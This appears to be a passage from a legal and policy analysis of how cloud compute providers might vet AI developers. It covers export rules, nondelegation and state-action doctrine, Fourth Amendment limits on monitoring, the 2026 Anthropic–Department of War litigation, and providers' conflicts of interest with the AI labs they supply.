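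The House of Representatives passed its own version by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to *Remote Access Security Act*, from the bill tracker The Lobby. The Senate sent both versions to its Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. As of June 2026, the date of the latest available records, both were still there and Congress had not enacted the change.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its remote-access rule in November. Its announcement credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule and names no statute. A press release need not cite a rule's legal basis, so the omission proves little. BIS can also reasonably argue that the 2018 Act already covers the rule, because the rule works through licences for shipping chips, and export law has long restricted shipments by final use. The argument would be weaker for chips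 that a foreign data centre already owns, because no export takes place when a new customer logs in.

Opponents can argue that Congress would have had little reason to consider the bill if BIS already had the power. But courts give little weight to unenacted bills, and legislators often propose to clarify powers that an agency already claims. Courts may never clearly settle the question, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS's decisions under it from most of the ordinary procedure for challenging agencies in court.

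Neither the rule nor the bill would give anyone authority over an ordinary American start-up. The summary in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as access by a foreign person through a network connection. A provider that refuses a domestic developer on safety grounds therefore cannot rely on export law, whether or not the Senate passes the bill.

### What Congress may hand to a private firm

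Even if Congress passed a law covering large training runs and told cloud firms to enforce it, the Constitution would limit how much Congress could let them decide. Legislative power belongs to Congress, which may let an agency fill in the details if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Statutes nearly always pass that test. Courts are more suspicious when the power goes to a private body, and lawyers call this further limit private nondelegation.

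The leading case is Carter v. Carter Coal (1936). Congress had passed a statute that let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agree on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, and the agreement would bind everyone else in the industry. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the competitors they were regulating. Congress then passed a new scheme in which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, change or reject them. The Court upheld that scheme in Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins (1940).

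Alpine Securities v. FINRA (2024) is closer to the situation of a refused customer. FINRA is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to belong to it, so an expelled firm has to close that business. FINRA had begun expedited proceedings to expel Alpine, and the expulsion would have taken effect before the public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reviewed it. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the merits or the time for Alpine to seek review had run out. The court found that Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that a private body could not have the final say, even temporarily, over whether it stayed in business. The ruling was preliminary, and it let FINRA's proceedings continue.

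In FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), the Supreme Court considered a private company's role in a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. The company estimates each quarter how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set what telecoms carriers must pay. The lower court had been troubled that the FCC almost always accepted the company's figures. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three, because the company only advises and the FCC has the power to decide.

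These cases leave considerable room for regulating compute through providers. A law that forbids a cloud firm to serve certain customers gives the firm a duty but hardly any power over others, like the laws that require banks and airlines to turn some people away. The cases suggest that a scheme is legally safest if a public body sets the threshold and the criteria, and can correct a provider that misapplies them. If a refusal would shut the developer down, *Alpine* suggests that the public body should review the refusal before it takes effect.

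If a regulation required a licence above 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the provider could apply it to the start-up with 4,000 chips using its billing records, and an official could repeat the calculation in a minute. If the law instead required providers to refuse anyone whose model posed an "unreasonable risk", each provider would have to decide what risk was unreasonable, perhaps for a company that competes with the provider's partner lab, and the arrangement would look much more like *Carter Coal*. Egan and Heim's proposal falls between these, since the government would define the "high-risk" profile but a provider would still judge whether a director's ties to a country of concern were "significant".

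The comparison with FINRA is also limited, because expulsion by FINRA shuts a broker out of the whole market, while a developer refused by one cloud firm can try another. The comparison would be much closer if a law required providers to share lists of suspect customers and honour each other's refusals.

The private nondelegation doctrine, however, limits only schemes that have a public mandate. It does not cover refusals that a provider makes at its own discretion, which are the ones critics object to most. A cloud firm that writes and enforces its own safety policy has received no power from Congress, so a customer has no delegation to challenge.

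### Why the Constitution seldom binds a provider

A developer that is refused service might instead claim a constitutional right to fair treatment, but the Constitution mostly restricts governments. The developer could sue a government agency under the Due Process Clause for closing its business without notice or a hearing. It could bring the same claim against a private firm only if the firm's conduct counted as state action.

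The Supreme Court has set a high bar for treating a private company as a state actor. In Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison (1974), a Pennsylvania electricity company cut off a customer, Catherine Jackson, for not paying. She argued that it owed her notice and a hearing first. The company held a state licence, worked under detailed regulation, and may have had a monopoly in its area. It had also filed its disconnection rule with the state regulator. The Court still held that the disconnection was not state action. If that company was not a state actor, a cloud firm with a dozen competitors and much lighter regulation is very unlikely to be one.

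In Manhattan Community Access Corporation v. Halleck (2019), the Court listed the main exceptions under which a private firm can be a state actor: when it performs a function that has traditionally belonged to government alone, when the government compels the particular act, or when the two act jointly. Renting out computers has never been an exclusive function of government. Compulsion is a more promising argument, because if a regulation leaves the provider no choice but to refuse, the customer can fairly call the refusal the government's decision and take its complaint to the government. Joint action would be hard to prove because customers rarely see the dealings between providers and the government.

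There are good reasons for the rule. It leaves people and companies free to make choices that a government could not, and without it every cancelled contract might become a constitutional case. Congress can also give customers statutory rights against private firms, as it has for people whom lenders turn down, but it has passed no such law for people who rent compute. Under the rule, a developer gets the most constitutional protection when a law required the refusal and the least when the provider acted on its own opinion, which is perverse from the standpoint of the argument from mandate.

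### Whether compelled monitoring is a search

The compulsion exception can also work against a government that orders providers to watch their customers. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) argues that if the law requires cloud firms to inspect customers' data, their monitoring may be an unconstitutional search. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, applies to a company that looks through files as the government's agent, but not to one that does so for its own reasons.

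Courts disagree about when a company that carries out a search becomes an agent of the government. Some ask whether the government knew about the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve itself. Others look for a public function, compulsion or close cooperation. Most recent cases involve internet companies that scan for images of child sexual abuse, and these companies have usually avoided becoming agents by pointing to a business reason for scanning. In United States v. Bebris (2021), Facebook's statement that it had such a reason was enough. Lu thinks cloud firms would find it harder to point to a business reason if a new law made them inspect training data. They do not appear to inspect it now, and they sell encryption and confidential computing to prevent themselves from being able to do so.

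A search also requires that the customer had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu relies on two Supreme Court decisions about mobile phones, Riley v. California (2014) and Carpenter v. United States (2018), in which the Court gave weight to how much digital records reveal. A developer that encrypts its data and keeps the key has deliberately hidden it. Lu concedes that billing records are different. In Smith v. Maryland (1979), the Court held that callers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial, because the telephone company records them for its own business. Chip-hours, dates and payment details are probably unprotected too.

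A provider might argue that customers consented by accepting its terms of service. Lu finds the courts divided here too. One federal court held that a Microsoft user who accepted the company's terms had consented to scanning of stored files, but an appeals court held in United States v. Warshak (2010) that an email provider's right of access did not remove its customers' privacy. Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not state in their terms that they will monitor customers' content for the police, which makes consent hard to establish.

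Lu adds a free-speech argument on the provider's behalf. A duty to report facts, such as the size of a training run, would probably survive a challenge. Requiring a provider to judge whether a model could serve "malicious" purposes would be legally riskier, because that judgment is an opinion. Requiring it to write software to break its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional, in Lu's view, because courts have treated some code as speech and the firm would be contradicting its public promises. Apple made a similar argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking a gunman's iPhone. The FBI unlocked the phone another way, and the courts never settled the question.

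One reply comes from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy. He compared it to writing in code or in a foreign language, and said the Fourth Amendment has never protected people from a clever translator. Lu answers that nobody can work out a modern encryption key by being clever, and that the Supreme Court has since taken more account of technology.

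A better reply is that a workable scheme does not need the protected data. Heim and colleagues' scheme would rely mainly on records that providers already keep. BIS's 2024 proposal would have required providers to report training runs they knew about, but not to search for others. Lu accepts that such a duty would not turn a provider into a government agent. In 2020, a federal appeals court likewise held that Google's duty to report abuse images it found was not a duty to look for them. Advocates model their proposals on banking rules that require banks to keep records and report large cash transactions, and the Supreme Court upheld the main duties in those rules in California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974).

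Foreign customers, the subject of most proposals so far, have an even weaker claim. The Supreme Court held in United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez (1990) that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's property in Mexico from a search by American agents. It is less clear whether the amendment would protect a foreign company's data in an American data centre.

So Lu's argument is a weak objection to identity checks and usage reports, but a serious obstacle to anything that requires reading a customer's code, such as checking whether the developer has run particular safety tests. Automatic screening could cause legal trouble even if providers have no duty to read code. If software flags a training run and officials open the customer's files before any employee has looked, some appeals courts would call that a new search and others would not. Lu admits that keeping to legally safe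 data has a drawback, because regulators may learn little about the risk from what is easy to measure.

The Fourth Amendment might not help a developer that has been refused compute either. Defendants in the abuse-image cases wanted courts to exclude evidence from a criminal trial. A start-up that loses its compute after an unlawful search is not being prosecuted, so it has no evidence to exclude. It would have to find out about the search and then seek an injunction.

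### When an official only asks

An official can avoid most of these limits by making a request instead of a rule. The Supreme Court considered this tactic in Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from unsuitable reading, but it could not ban a book or punish anyone. It sent a wholesale distributor lists of objectionable titles, thanked him in advance for his cooperation, and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what he had done. The distributor stopped filling orders for the books. The publishers sued, and the Court held that Rhode Island was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

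NRA v. Vullo (2024) applied the same principle to financial services. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered the insurance market Lloyd's lenient treatment of unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this allegation, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. An official may try to persuade a company, but may not threaten it with regulatory action to punish a third party for its views. After the case returned to the appeals court, that court granted Vullo immunity from damages in 2025 because it held that earlier cases had not made it clear enough that her conduct was unlawful.

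The third case makes such claims much harder to bring. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), two states and several social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court held six to three that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the officials had gone too far. The plaintiffs could not show that pressure from a particular official had caused a particular platform to restrict them and was likely to do so again. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate content and had begun to do so before much of the contact with officials.

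Suppose an official telephoned the provider before it sent the start-up its one-line refusal, while the provider had an export licence pending. The official issued no order, so a court has nothing to review. The provider can say it was applying its own policy, and under *Jackson* it owes the start-up no hearing. If the start-up hears a rumour about the call and sues the government, it will have to show that the call led to the refusal. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* failed on a similar point, and the start-up's task is hard because any cloud firm has commercial reasons to turn a customer away. In Bovens's terms, no forum can question the official or the provider, and each can say the other made the decision. Washington's reported pressure on Nvidia in 2026 over its cloud customers raises the same difficulty on a larger scale.

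All three cases also concerned speech. A publisher or lobbying group that loses its distributor or insurer because of its opinions has a First Amendment claim, but a developer that loses its compute because of its investors' nationality or the size of its model usually does not. The developer could cite the decisions that protect code and argue that training a model is also expression, but no court has yet extended them that far.

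Officials need to talk to providers informally. An intelligence agency may know that a customer is a front for a foreign army but be unable to publish its evidence, and the provider would want to be told. *Vullo* allows such warnings. But the provider cannot easily tell a warning from a threat when the same government decides on its licences, and the customer cannot judge which it was because it does not hear the conversation.

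### The order to stop dealing with Anthropic

On February 27, 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on X that, effective immediately, no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He also said he was having the company designated a "supply chain risk". The court ruling reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* quotes his announcement in full. His department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, had wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

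Those words covered selling to Anthropic as well as buying from it. Anthropic rents nearly all its compute, so on a literal reading any cloud firm with a military contract would have had to give up either the contract or one of the industry's largest customers. The government's lawyers later gave the court a much narrower reading, under which contractors would not lose military work for using Anthropic's products elsewhere in their business. But they would not agree to an injunction against the ban, and Hegseth did not withdraw it. Several law firms warned clients that military contractors might want to reconsider their ties with Anthropic. These warnings show that the announcement worried contractors, but not that any compute provider cut Anthropic off.

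In August, Judge Rita Lin held the ban unlawful in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and argued that the court should therefore assume he had not meant to do so. Lin rejected this argument because the department chooses its own contractors and could enforce the ban by "quietly declining" to give future work to firms that ignored it. She treated the post as a final decision that a court could review. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that she permanently barred the administration from enforcing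 its measures.

Anthropic could win this part of its case because Hegseth had publicly named the company and addressed its business partners. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* had to infer the link between the officials and the platforms. If Hegseth's staff had called a few cloud firms instead, Anthropic would have found it much harder to prove what the staff had asked for, and a start-up without its resources might not have tried.

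A second case went the other way. Hegseth had also excluded Claude from the department's supply chain under a 2018 procurement statute, and in September the D.C. Circuit upheld that exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority rejected both constitutional claims. It found that the department had given Anthropic prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion, and had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its opinions. The statutes also differ, since the one in Lin's case concerns sabotage by "an adversary" and the 2018 one concerns the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product.

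The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not restore the wider ban on suppliers. The court describes the 2018 statute as letting an agency bar contracts with a supplier and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work. Neither power covers a cloud firm that rents chips to Anthropic for Anthropic's commercial business.

Hegseth's announcement also made a version of the argument from mandate against the developer. He wrote that the fate of the armed forces was for the president and the American people to decide, "not unelected tech executives". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California answered that sellers are free to set terms. It said that a vendor does not become a saboteur by insisting on a restriction, and that the department could buy from someone else. The D.C. Circuit's majority was less protective of sellers. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision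 Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association, the majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk because of what it does, whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that a contractor would now pose a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department thinks unreasonable.

A cloud firm with government contracts could face the same treatment if it wrote safety conditions into its terms and applied them to a federal agency. The best reply to the argument from mandate relies on a firm's freedom to choose its customers and terms, and that freedom is therefore less secure when the customer is the government. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's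 *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

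## The objection that providers judge their own competitors

Even if Congress gave cloud firms a clear mandate to vet AI developers, the firms would be judging customers that may be their rivals, and they would gain from refusing those rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to AI developers while selling AI models of their own, and they own shares in some of the developers. The Supreme Court objected to a similar arrangement in *Carter Coal*, where coal producers would have helped set rules for their competitors.

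The objection applies even if everyone acts in good faith. A US federal judge who owns a single share in a company must withdraw from its cases, even if nobody shows that the share would have affected the ruling. A provider's compliance officer who has dealt with a partner lab for years may sincerely find its answers more reassuring than a newcomer's.

### Who supplies, owns and competes with whom

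Anthropic's ties are the best documented, because it had to disclose them before its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. At the offer price, those stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Converting all its loan notes would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6%, but a cap on its stake currently prevents this.

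Anthropic has promised to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 for compute, whether or not it uses the capacity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, adds that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's model Claude to their cloud customers and keep a fee. Those sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

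Google sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses that Anthropic is pursuing, and Amazon sells its Nova models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may prioritize their own needs or other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning does not mean that Amazon or Google has done this.

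Microsoft's oldest tie is to OpenAI. Its investment there had reached $13.75 billion by October 2024, according to press reports collected in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff study. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019 but no longer is. It has since bought into Anthropic as well, joining a $26 billion private share sale in which Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

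At Anthropic's IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, Nvidia's $10 billion buys only about 0.7% of the company. Nvidia has much more at stake in its own customers. Dina (2026), in *Huang*, reports that it holds $99 billion in shares of companies that buy its chips. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* adds up its other commitments, most of them guarantees for new data centres. These ties can overlap. PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic signed a $35 billion cloud agreement with Lambda, a neocloud that Nvidia backs. Nvidia is to supply the chips and holds the lease on the data centre.

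Nvidia had planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but the talks reportedly broke down in January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says*, 2026).

| Provider | Main labs it supplies | Money in those labs | Its own AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6% of Anthropic | Nova |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% of Anthropic | Gemini |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $13.75 billion in OpenAI by October 2024; Anthropic shares in November 2026 | Phi |
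| Nvidia | Most labs, through cloud firms | $10 billion of Anthropic shares in November 2026 | Open-source models |

### The provider that checks itself

A know-your-customer duty would make cloud firms vet the labs that rent from them, but not their own AI projects. Suppose the law required vetting for anyone who ordered enough compute for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A lab renting from Google Cloud would have to name its owners, explain the project and wait for an answer. Google DeepMind could start a run of the same size immediately, on chips its parent company owns. Amazon and Microsoft could do the same, since the FTC notes that all three cloud firms in its study develop their own models.

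In-house training would still face some regulation, because California's SB 53 covers Google too. But if providers' duties extended to in-house use, as Heim and colleagues recommend, Google would be vetting itself, and an employee who ought to delay a Gemini training run would have to delay their own company's product. An outside inspector could solve this problem, but the government would then no longer be relying on the provider.

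A rule that covered only customers would also give providers an information advantage. Google, for example, would learn months ahead that a rival planned a large training run, how many chips the run needed and what it was for, while the rival would learn nothing about Gemini.

A provider would have to vet its partner labs because they are also its customers, but it would have strong reasons to approve them. Suppose Google's compliance staff halted an Anthropic training run and Anthropic's market value fell by 1%. At the IPO valuation, that would be a loss of $15 billion, and Google's share would be about $2 billion. Few compliance officers would want to cause their employer a loss of that size. A provider that wrongly approves its own partner may be a bigger danger to the public than one that wrongly refuses a rival, because the partner is the one training the very large models. Critics mostly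 worry about wrongful refusals.

### How favouritism could work under a safety duty

An outright ban on competitors would be easy to spot and hard to defend. Vetting, however, gives a provider ordinary-looking reasons to question, delay or reject customers, and any of these can hurt a rival.

Delay is probably the easiest way for a provider to use vetting against a competitor. If vetting had held up the start-up's order for 4,000 chips from October 2025 to March 2026, as chip rents rose, its contract would have cost $82 million instead of $60 million. While the provider is still reviewing the application, there is no refusal to question.

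A provider could also demand stricter proof from rivals. It could accept a signed statement from its partner lab but ask the start-up to identify every investor behind every fund that holds its shares, which is far more than Egan and Heim's scheme requires. It could use any vague term in the rule to justify the extra questions.

A customer that passes vetting still has to get its chips, which arrive in batches, and the cloud firm chooses whose order to fill first. If the firm puts its partner lab first, it can say that it finished vetting the partner earlier or that the partner has better security, and both claims may be true.

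Vetting can harm a rival even when the provider approves the rival's project, because the rival's forms contain commercial secrets. The provider learns who is funding the project, what it is for and when training will start, all of which would interest its own model-building team. FTC staff found that at least one cloud firm already tracked how often customers used its own models compared with other companies' models, and used those figures in business decisions. A strict barrier between the compliance team and the model team would help if someone outside the firm checked it.

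A provider that wanted to hold back a rival without getting caught would do better to delay its order than to refuse it. Refusal does the most damage, but it leaves the most evidence, because the customer has a dated email and may later find out that the provider accepted a similar order from somebody else.

### When refusing a rival would pay

A simple model shows when a provider would gain from refusing a competitor of its partner lab. It is only an illustration, and apart from the start-up's rent, its inputs are invented. Let *s* be the provider's stake in the partner lab, *V* the value that the refusal shifts from the customer to that lab, and *M* the margin the provider loses on the customer. Refusing pays if

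s × V > M.

A provider that owns 20% of a partner lab gains $20 million if refusing to supply a rival shifts $100 million of value to that lab. Its losses from the refusal depend on whether anyone else wants the chips.

Suppose no other customer wants the chips. The provider has already paid for the hardware, so refusing the start-up costs it the $82 million rent, less perhaps $12 million saved on electricity and support. It loses $70 million to gain $20 million, a net loss of $50 million. Now suppose there is a queue, and another customer takes the chips two weeks later at the same price. The provider loses two weeks' rent, about $3 million, and comes out $17 million ahead. If the next customer pays more, the refusal costs it nothing.

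Scarcity also raises the other side of the inequality, because a refused customer is less able to rent elsewhere when every cloud firm is full. Suppose the start-up would eventually have taken $1 billion of value from other AI developers, 40% of it from the partner lab. If the refusal has a one in four chance of stopping the start-up, the expected shift is $1 billion × 0.4 × 0.25, which gives the $100 million above. If the start-up can easily rent elsewhere and the chance is only one in fifty, the expected shift is $8 million. The provider's 20% of that is $1.6 million, less than the two weeks' rent.

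A provider's incentive to hold back a rival also depends on the size of its stake. If $100 million shifts from a rival to Anthropic, Amazon's 14.6% stake gains $14.6 million. Nvidia's 0.7% gains about $700,000, which is little incentive. A provider that trains its own models keeps the whole $100 million when it shifts to those models, so Gemini gives Google a stronger reason to hold back a rival than its shares in Anthropic do. Selling those shares would remove only the smaller part of Google's motive, though discussions of this conflict tend to concentrate on the stakes.

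The model leaves out some gains, such as the fees a cloud firm earns when its partner lab sells more. It also leaves out the risk of getting caught. If *F* is the cost of exposure, including fines and lost customers, and *q* is the chance of it, refusing pays only if

s × V > M + q × F.

A safety or security duty could lower *q*, though it would not create the motive. A cloud firm with no such duty would have to explain why it turned away $82 million, whereas a firm with one can say it had doubts about the customer, which an outsider would find hard to disprove.

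It is uncertain how often chips are scarce enough for this. Microsoft said in July 2024 that it was short of AI capacity, but shortages come and go, and when capacity is plentiful, a provider that refused a customer would lose most of the rent.

### What investigators and reporters have found

The FTC staff study is the most detailed evidence, because the agency could compel companies to answer. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Staff examined the contracts and internal documents that these companies supplied up to September 2024 about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. Staff redacted many passages before publication and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

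Under the terms staff described, the cloud firms received equity and a share of revenue, and the labs had to spend much of the money invested in them on their investor's cloud. Staff concluded that an investor with these incentives might consider limiting other developers' access to compute. This is a prediction about motives, and staff did not report that any firm had limited access.

Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one partnership effectively stopped the lab from releasing a new model on its own service before the model was available on the partner's cloud. Such arrangements let a provider influence its partner lab, but they are weak evidence of how it would treat other labs.

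The findings on sensitive information are more relevant to vetting. One cloud firm saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and a document described a partnership as a "crystal ball" for future infrastructure needs. At least one firm had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Partner labs had agreed to share much of this information. But cloud firms also see usage data for the many other models they host, and Microsoft was hosting nearly 1,700 in May 2024. These findings show that cloud firms can use rivals' information and have made some use of the usage data.

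Staff also found signs that computing was scarce. In 2023 one cloud firm wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing and could not commit to long contracts. The partnerships' large computing needs may have contributed to this, according to the study, but a firm with limited chips might prefer long contracts even without the partnerships.

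Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part from the FTC's study (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). Seven months later, *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a review by the law firm Troutman, still considered the study's significance uncertain under the Trump administration. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened the inquiry, remained concerned in November 2026, when she told Axios that the cloud firms' stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

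*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, describes the parent companies of the three hyperscalers as suppliers, investors, customers and competitors of the same businesses. Smaller providers have conflicts too. Nvidia and OpenAI had invested in CoreWeave, which sold compute to OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's parent. Nvidia had also invested in Nebius.

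According to Ramzanali, the three leading developers' best closed models were available in 2025 as built-in services only on clouds whose owners had a financial stake in the developer. GPT-5 was on Microsoft's cloud, Claude on Amazon's and Google's, and Gemini on Google's. Microsoft now sells Claude too, but it has also become a shareholder in Anthropic, so Claude still fits the pattern.

The map is good evidence of incentives, but two of the paper's claims about conduct go further than their source, the FTC study. The paper says that hyperscalers gave preferential prices to labs they invest in. FTC staff found discounts larger than some advertised ones, but could not tell how they compared with the private discounts other large customers negotiate. The paper also says that one hyperscaler gave a start-up lower priority for scarce chips to serve a large partner. The cited passage describes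 the hyperscaler as unable to serve start-ups without long contracts, but does not establish that it held chips back for a partner.

Nvidia's AI Compute Partnership is closer to a case of a supplier choosing its customers' customers. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026), Nvidia sells chips to a cloud firm and promises to rent back any capacity the firm cannot fill, in return for a share of the revenue the chips earn. The first two partners were the Australian firms Sharon AI, which signed for up to 40,000 chips, and Firmus, which signed for up to 170,000.

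On August 27, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had told some cloud firms they could rent these chips only to customers it approved. Sophia, summarising the article for Reuters, writes that Nvidia also preferred several smaller AI firms to one large customer. Some potential partners disliked how much control Nvidia wanted, and some Nvidia employees worried about antitrust scrutiny. The Journal, citing unnamed sources, said Nvidia had paused some of the deals.

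Nvidia denied the pause, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. An Nvidia spokesperson said the model was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". The statement does not mention the reported approval condition.

If the report is right, Nvidia could decide which developers rented from a cloud firm it did not own. That doesn't make the condition favouritism, because Nvidia would have to pay for the capacity if a tenant failed, and a guarantor normally wants to know who the tenants are. Its reported preference for smaller firms would even have helped the start-up with its order for 4,000 chips. The preference might have suited Nvidia too, since a few giant customers can bargain hard and some of them design their own chips. But a start-up that Nvidia did not approve would have been unable to rent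 the capacity because of a contract it was not party to.

None of this evidence shows a provider using a safety or security rule to hold back a rival. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes Nvidia's reported demand in November that cloud partners sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. The demand burdens competitors of American labs, but pressure from Washington is enough to explain it.

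The absence of such a case is only weak evidence that providers behave well. The FTC's documents predate any general duty for American cloud firms to vet AI developers, so providers had little vetting power to abuse. A stronger test would compare approval times and rejection rates for rivals and non-rivals of similar size and creditworthiness. Providers have these figures but do not have to publish them.

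### Why providers might treat rivals fairly

Providers already supply companies that compete with them. Google and Amazon rent vast amounts of compute to Anthropic, whose Claude competes with Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, rents capacity to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month, according to the website The State of AI. Microsoft sells Claude alongside the models of OpenAI, its older partner. Ramzanali also cites a Reuters report from June 2025 about a cloud deal between Google and OpenAI, which competes with both Gemini and Google's partner lab, Anthropic. These deals suggest that the providers are not trying to deny their competitors compute.

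These are some of the largest buyers in the world, though, and refusing them would be extremely expensive. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. Google and Amazon also profit from Anthropic as shareholders. How they treat Anthropic is therefore poor evidence of how they would treat a small developer in which they own no shares.

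Supporters of the providers have a better argument when they point out that some small developers grow. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and now has shares worth $161 billion and a very large customer. It would have missed both if it had treated Anthropic as a threat in 2023. The lost margin *M* in the model should therefore include future business. If the start-up has even a 1% chance of becoming a customer worth $5 billion in profit, turning it away costs an expected $50 million, far more than the $20 million gain. This seriously weakens the claim that scarcity makes refusals nearly free. The problem is smaller if the start-up would come back later anyway, or if the manager who decides is judged on this year's results.

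A provider also has its reputation to consider, because developers that suspect a cloud firm of favouring its partner lab, or of passing their plans to its model team, can take their next contract elsewhere. TechRadar's *Nvidia is reportedly reshuffling its cloud efforts to better combat growing competition* reports internal speculation that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was reluctant to expand the company's cloud service for fear of losing customers. The service now mainly supports Nvidia's work on open-source models. But fear of losing customers protects a developer only if it has another provider to turn to and can tell that something is wrong. A start-up whose application is still under review after four months may think the provider is just slow.

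Some defenders point out that Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. This limits the two companies' control over Anthropic, but they still have a reason to favour it, because they gain if the shares rise in value.

Antitrust law gives providers another reason for restraint. A dominant company that uses its control of a vital input to cripple a competitor risks a lawsuit from the government or the competitor. Nvidia's reported retreat in August suggests the risk can change a supplier's behaviour before anyone sues. According to The Next Web, no regulator had opened an inquiry into the programme at the time, and the pressure came from Nvidia's own staff.

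Cloud firms have much less to fear from antitrust law than Nvidia, which dominates its own market. FTC staff stress that any harm to competition would depend on what substitutes customers have, and American courts rarely treat a company as a monopolist if it has less than half of its market. By Ramzanali's figures for late 2024, Amazon had 31% of the cloud market, Microsoft 24% and Google 11%. A start-up that accused a cloud firm of favouring its partner lab would probably have to prove first that the firm dominates some narrower market, such as large clusters available at short notice. It would then have to show that the firm's stated safety concern was a pretext, and only the firm has the vetting records needed to show that.

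## Nvidia's screening of cloud customers in 2026

Between July and November 2026, Nvidia and companies that sell its chips reportedly began choosing which cloud firms to supply based on who those firms' customers were. The aim was to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies and had little to do with AI safety. But the case is a rare example of suppliers controlling AI developers two steps down the supply chain, and it began before any US rule clearly restricted renting chips. Nvidia has not published its conditions, so most of what outsiders know comes from reporters' unnamed sources.

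### An approved list and a quota

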